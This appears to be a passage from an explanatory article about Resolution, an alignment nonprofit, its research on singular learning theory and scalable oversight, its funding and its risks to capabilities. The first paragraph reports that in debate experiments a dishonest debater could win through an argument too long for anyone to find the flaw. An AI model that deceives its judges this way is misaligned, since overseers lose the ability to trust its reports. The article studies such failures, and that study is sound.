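Resolution hopes to get the settings from scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. In one version, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Irving describes an obstacle that Beth Barnes found at OpenAI when she had people debate physics problems before a judge. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the mistake, even if the honest debater suspected there was one. Irving believes that other forms of scalable oversight could have the same problem, and he knows of no good solution.

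Even if honesty were the best strategy in debate, the method would be useless if training never reached it. Irving does not expect anyone to specify a superintelligence's goals precisely in time. He hopes instead that a system that starts close enough to good behaviour will move closer to it as it helps to train its successors. Whether training has this property depends on how networks learn, so learning theory could also help to answer that question.

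### Would it make AI more capable?

A theory that gives developers more control over what networks learn could also help them build more powerful ones. Hoogland argues that alignment techniques are ordinary training techniques with different data. For example, reinforcement learning can improve reasoning by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems, or make an assistant more helpful by rewarding answers people prefer. A better method of choosing data would improve both. In the experiment with connected grids, researchers used susceptibilities to find data that taught a skill sooner, which is a gain in capability. The steam-engine analogy also supports this point, since thermodynamics helped engineers get more work from their fuel.

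When Filan asked about this in 2024, Murfet was very uncertain. He thought the answer depended on whether AI progress would stall without a deep new insight. If it would, a better theory of learning might provide that insight and bring dangerous systems closer. If developers could reach dangerous capabilities without new theory, his group's work would make little difference to the pace. He preferred to go ahead because it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face disaster and then learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it. He would reconsider if progress stalled and theory seemed likely to restart it.

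AI capabilities have kept growing rapidly since then, with no sign that singular learning theory was responsible. By Murfet's reasoning, this makes the work less risky. The expense of measuring susceptibilities also limits the risk by making the methods less attractive commercially, but this may not last, since developers can measure them on a smaller model.

Resolution plans to publish its work openly by default, after a review for possible misuse. The review is necessary for the pace of progress and also for safety, because someone who can calculate which data would suppress a harmful behaviour could reverse the target and calculate which data would promote it.

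### From Timaeus to Resolution

Much of the work on applying the theory to alignment came from Timaeus, a nonprofit. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI* introduces Hoogland and Murfet as its founders. In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute started a larger nonprofit, Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. The institute's team had been running the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the fund's first grants and puts the total funding at £27 million.

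Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has awarded Resolution up to $160 million. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and Resolution will receive the other $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Resolution plans to use the money for singular learning theory and other research, including scalable oversight, game theory, methods for estimating the probability of rare failures, and how models acquire consistent personalities.

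Its founders give several reasons for starting a new organisation. They believe that the AI companies have focused too much of their safety research on a few empirical approaches, and that no large organisation specialises in alignment theory. They expect partial successes in different areas to fill each other's gaps, which is more likely if the researchers work together. An independent organisation could also warn the public more easily if it found only obstacles. They also think that AI can now do useful mathematical research, and that its theoretical work is easier to check because researchers can test an idea with a proof as well as an experiment.

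They know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and they say that all of theirs could fail. They aim for guarantees that hold under certain assumptions about training. They accept that real training may not satisfy those assumptions exactly, and they do not plan to prove that neural networks are safe. They are not confident that automated research will produce results in time, even if the AI systems doing it are honest, because mistakes of scientific judgement can be very hard to catch. Irving's single most likely forecast is that superintelligence will arrive within two to three years.

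As of early December 2026, Resolution's main published result on singular learning theory appears to be the September experiment with reward models. Resolution does not seem to have published a guarantee for any training method, or a successful forecast of how a large model would behave in unfamiliar conditions. Irving says he would value a convincing demonstration that alignment is hard as much as a positive result, since it could show which methods to abandon or give governments a reason to slow AI development.
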